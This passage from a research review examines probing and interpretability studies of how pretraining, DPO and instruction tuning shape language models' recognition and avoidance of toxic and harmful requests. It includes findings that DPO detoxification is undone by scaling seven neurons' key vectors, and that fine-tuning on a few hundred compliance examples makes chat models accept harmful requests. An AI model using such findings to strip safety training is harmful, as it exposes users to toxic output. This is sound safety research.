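High refusal rates alone are weaker evidence. When a researcher added Vicuna's short description of a polite assistant to the prompt, Pythia's refusals of harmful requests rose from 13% to 100%. Many of these refusals were worded as an inability to do the task, and without a matching refusal rate for harmless requests, the result could mean that Pythia had begun to refuse everything.

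Later work has questioned whether a prompt can adequately replace tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that URIAL still did worse than instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, especially with more capable base models. Better examples narrowed the gap. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data also suggests that a prompt is not an adequate replacement.

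But neither objection is mainly about harm. A model may need thousands of examples to get better at maths and only a few to decline an obvious request for help with a burglary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure allows for this difference because it treats each task separately. By this measure, URIAL suggests that a short program is enough to get safe replies to plainly harmful requests from the base model.

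The same may not hold for borderline cases. Most of the trouble with chat models described above came from harmless posts about vulnerable groups and from disagreements over where toxicity begins, and three examples provide little information about either. Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its preference-trained version increasing numbers of labelled comments and recording how many each needs to reach the same AUC and the same rate of false alarms. If preference training mainly adjusts the threshold, both models should need a similar number of labelled comments to rank comments well, but different numbers to decide which ones to flag.

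## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the tests so far depend on a prompt, so a poor score may reflect the prompt instead of what the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether toxic and harmless texts produce different patterns in a model's internal activity. They can also compare the same model's activity before and after preference training.

### What a linear probe measures

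A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the model turns the final list into next-token probabilities. GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to these numbers. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations h, and look for the weights w and constant b that best predict the labels:

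P(toxic) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe's weights define a direction, and the further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the probe's toxicity score. Some researchers instead find a direction by subtracting the average activations of harmless texts from those of harmful ones. Neither method changes the model's own weights.

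Probing doesn't involve asking the model a question, so a bias toward answering "No" can't distort the result. A probe may therefore find information that a prompt misses. But it can't show that the model uses this information. A probe could probably also detect spelling mistakes, but that wouldn't mean the model avoids making them. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Li and colleagues did in the 4chan experiment.

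People also supply the labels that teach the probe which text to count as toxic. But a probe for GPT-2 medium has only 1,025 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each, which is a short program by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure. A good score would therefore suggest that the model learned most of what it needs to recognise toxic text during pretraining, but only if the probe detects toxicity and not something that happens to accompany it.

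### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used a probe to study how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained the probe on 90% of a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's activations averaged over each comment's tokens. It labelled 94% of the remaining comments correctly. That may be only slightly better than labelling every comment non-toxic, which would score 92% if toxic comments were as rare as in CivilComments.

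The researchers then looked for weights in GPT-2 that promote toxic words. Each layer contains 4,096 units called neurons, and each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the list of activations that reaches the neurons, together they add

Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

to it. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value vector determines which words it makes more likely.

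Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Some promote swear words, and others insults such as "idiots" and "losers". One promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". People use these words both to abuse others and to complain about abuse, so the probe's direction may combine the two.

For the DPO training, the researchers created 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and wrote the other while the researchers used the probe to push it towards toxic text. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. The table shows Perspective's average toxicity score for continuations of 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, along with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

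| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted from the last layer | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One toxic value vector subtracted from the last layer | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the probe's direction nearly halved toxicity, which is better evidence than the 94% accuracy that the direction matters to what GPT-2 writes.

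DPO reduced toxicity further but hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons were less active. Small changes across many earlier neurons had together shifted the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons become active.

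Suppose x · k for a toxic neuron is 2 before DPO, so its activation is about 1.95. If the shift lowers x · k to 0.2, the activation falls to about 0.12, and the neuron adds 6% as much of its value vector as before. Multiplying the key vector by 10 brings x · k back to 2 and the activation to about 1.95. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of the seven neurons closest to the probe's direction by 10, and toxicity returned to its original level.

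These results support the elicited account for avoidance. GPT-2 became less toxic while keeping the weights that promote toxic words, so DPO changed how often it used an ability it still had. The restored toxicity is weaker evidence than it looks, because making toxic neurons ten times more sensitive might raise toxicity in any model.

The study provides less evidence about recognition. It didn't have GPT-2 label texts before and after DPO, and the vectors it tracked promote toxic words, which is different from identifying a toxic comment. The training data also favoured the result. The probe had guided the generation of the toxic half of each pair, so DPO was learning to avoid text defined by a direction GPT-2 already had. Human comparisons might have taught GPT-2 distinctions it lacked.

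### The same training in larger models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. Their Jigsaw probes all scored above 91%. To measure how much the toxic neurons contributed, they set only those neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. The scores below come from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier.

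| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small changes to neurons throughout the model. Just over half of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others moved them towards it. The "four groups" in the last column consist of neurons that moved the activations away. These groups reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, which is unsurprising because Yang and colleagues had selected them for changing in the helpful direction.

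So DPO does more than reduce the activation of a few toxic neurons. But the value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions in all four models, which fits the conclusion that DPO preserves most of what the models learned in pretraining.

The researchers also tried to imitate DPO without any training. They adjusted neurons in the base models according to whether the neurons' value vectors pointed towards or away from the probe's direction. Even the weakest of three published settings matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, although the output overlapped less with real Wikipedia text. A base model and a direction fitted to labelled comments were therefore enough to reduce toxicity without preference pairs. This is good evidence for the elicited account of avoidance, including in a model as recent as Llama 3.1.

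### Probes on base and chat models

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, found that simple probes separated harmful requests from normal ones about equally well in base and chat models, with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers. If preference training created this recognition, the probes should have done much better on chat models. The researchers tested five model families, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they used harmful requests instead of toxic text.

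The base and chat models differed in their middle layers. Zhou and colleagues applied each model's output step to these layers to see which words each layer would predict. In Llama 2 Chat, normal requests led to positive words, and harmful requests led to negative words and the beginnings of refusals. The base model predicted similar formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. The researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that later training connects these concepts to refusals, which is very close to the elicited account.

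The classifier could have detected differences in style or vocabulary rather than harmfulness, because the harmful requests came from three benchmarks while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. As a check, the researchers classified requests from the activations before the first layer, and accuracy was near chance. But they used only the last token, which at that stage contains no information about the rest of the request. After one layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, accuracy was nearly 80%. One layer is enough to pick up which words a request contains, but probably not to work out whether it is ethical.

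*Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. It plots the activations for 256 pairs of harmful and benign prompts. The two kinds of prompt are well separated in the tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B but mixed together in the untuned versions. However, a plot can show only a few of the dimensions in a model's activations, and a probe could still separate the two kinds along another dimension. Both results could be right if later training makes an existing difference much larger.

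A broader comparison, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), examined moral language in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Every moral category tested was linearly separable in every base model. Post-training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, but the paper concludes that it did not create them. Separability here means only an AUC above 0.55, so it covers weak distinctions as well as strong ones. The categories also concern moral language in general, so a model could separate them and still be poor at recognising abuse.

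### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in a chat model may just be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues distinguished recognition of harm from upcoming refusal in the three chat models from the first section by recording activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the special tokens that the chat format adds after it.

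The most informative requests were those the models handled wrongly, either by accepting harmful ones or by refusing harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations grouped these requests by whether they were harmful. At the end of the special tokens, the activations instead grouped them by whether the model refused. The researchers therefore calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 Chat, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

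Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show what each direction represents. The researchers devised a "reply inversion" test in which agreeing and refusing have different meanings. After the request, they ask whether it could cause harm and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful now has to give the agreeable answer. The results for Qwen2 were:

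| Request | Change to the activations | Typical effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | "No" becomes "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | "Certainly" becomes "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction produced fewer "No" answers. It would have produced more if the direction only made the model more likely to refuse, so the direction must have affected the model's judgement of the request. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test shows that the model uses the information.

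The direction could still represent alarming subject matter instead of harm. Some harmless requests contain alarming words, such as the question about how to "kill the lights". When the models wrongly refused such requests, the harmfulness direction correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of them as harmless. This is evidence that the direction doesn't simply respond to alarming words, though the harmless examples used to calculate it could include similar requests from the same dataset.

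The direction was less reliable for harmful requests that the models accepted. It identified 93.9% of them in Llama 2 Chat, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Some misses may come from the threshold, which the researchers left at zero. Still, the figures don't support the idea that a chat model nearly always recognises the harm when it complies.

All three are chat models, so these results can't show which stage of training produced the harmfulness direction. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. Preference training might likewise change refusals without changing recognition, although it uses far more data. The researchers also report that the refusal direction was similarly stable, so the experiment doesn't show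 that the harmfulness direction is more stable.

Running the test on base models would be more informative. Researchers could calculate a harmfulness direction at the end of a request in the same way. However, a base model has no fixed chat format, so they would have to choose where to look for refusal.

### Probes that detect vocabulary

The most important control for a probe is an untrained network. In an exploratory study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Maruyama and Pace ran probes on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished model. The harmful prompts came from seven categories of the BeaverTails dataset, including hate speech, discrimination and violence, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. They calculated a direction for each category from the average activations and measured its AUC on held-out prompts.

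The probe's AUC was already about 0.9 when Olmo 3's weights were still close to random, before the model could have learned anything about harm. Even a random network gives different words different activations, and prompts about drugs or violence contain words that seldom appear in ordinary instructions. A probe can separate the two sets of prompts using this difference alone.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. For some categories, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum, so the rewriting had not removed every clue.

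These results are preliminary. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and the two versions that Maruyama and Pace posted describe the reworded results for violence and privacy differently. One version carries an automated moderation notice rejecting it under a rule against text written or edited with language models, so the rejection is not a judgement on the experiments.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same point more fully in *False Sense of Security*. They found that probes could separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% too. The table shows how probes trained on one harmful dataset performed on another, AdvBench.

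| Model | Base, same datasets | Base, AdvBench | Tuned, same datasets | Tuned, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.2% | 33.1% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 46.7% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 45.7% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

All the AdvBench requests are harmful, so these percentages are the share that the probes caught. A badly placed threshold could explain some of the failure, and AUC would have been a better measure. But a bad threshold less easily explains the results of another test, in which the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the new requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless requests, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing.

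High accuracy on both base and chat models, as Zhou and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that the two share a concept of harm, because both may just preserve the same differences in wording. Swear words alone could likewise explain much of the 94% accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported.

A probe can fail even when the model can recognise harm. Wang and colleagues' probes missed this ability in the tuned models. When asked directly whether requests were safe, those models classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets, including AdvBench. The researchers didn't report this test for the base models, where it would have been better evidence about pretraining.

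### Following recognition through training

Maruyama and Pace also tested their directions on harmful requests paired with harmless versions created by Wang and colleagues. Because the two requests in each pair have almost the same structure, a probe has fewer differences unrelated to harm that it can use to tell them apart. On these pairs, the AUC started near chance and generally rose during pretraining. This rise is better evidence than the original AUC of 0.9 that Olmo 3 learned something about harm before instruction tuning.

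Comparing the later checkpoints also separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of DPO. The harmfulness directions changed most between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, and little during DPO. The hate speech direction also moved somewhat closer to the general harmfulness direction at instruction tuning. If these directions reflect recognition, preference training did little to reorganise it in Olmo 3. But instruction tuning could have rearranged all of the model's activations, changing the directions without making the model any better or worse at recognising harm.

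The researchers also added directions from different checkpoints to the finished model's activations. The earliest directions often made its output incoherent. Those from about 100,000 training steps onwards predictably increased refusals when added in small amounts, although directions from the tuned checkpoints had a much stronger effect. By then, pretraining had apparently produced something that could still affect whether the finished model refused.

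Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested toxic text more directly in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, running probes on 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For toxicity they used ToxiGen, a dataset where the hostility is mostly implicit, so a probe can't rely on swear words alone. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. Differences in vocabulary can't easily explain the rise, because even an untrained network preserves them.

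Qian and colleagues then calculated a toxicity direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, before any instruction tuning or preference training, and used it to steer AmberChat, the instruction-tuned version. At a moderate strength, this roughly halved the share of toxic output with almost no effect on perplexity. Like any direction fitted to labels, this one doesn't show that the half-trained model could have identified toxic text when asked.
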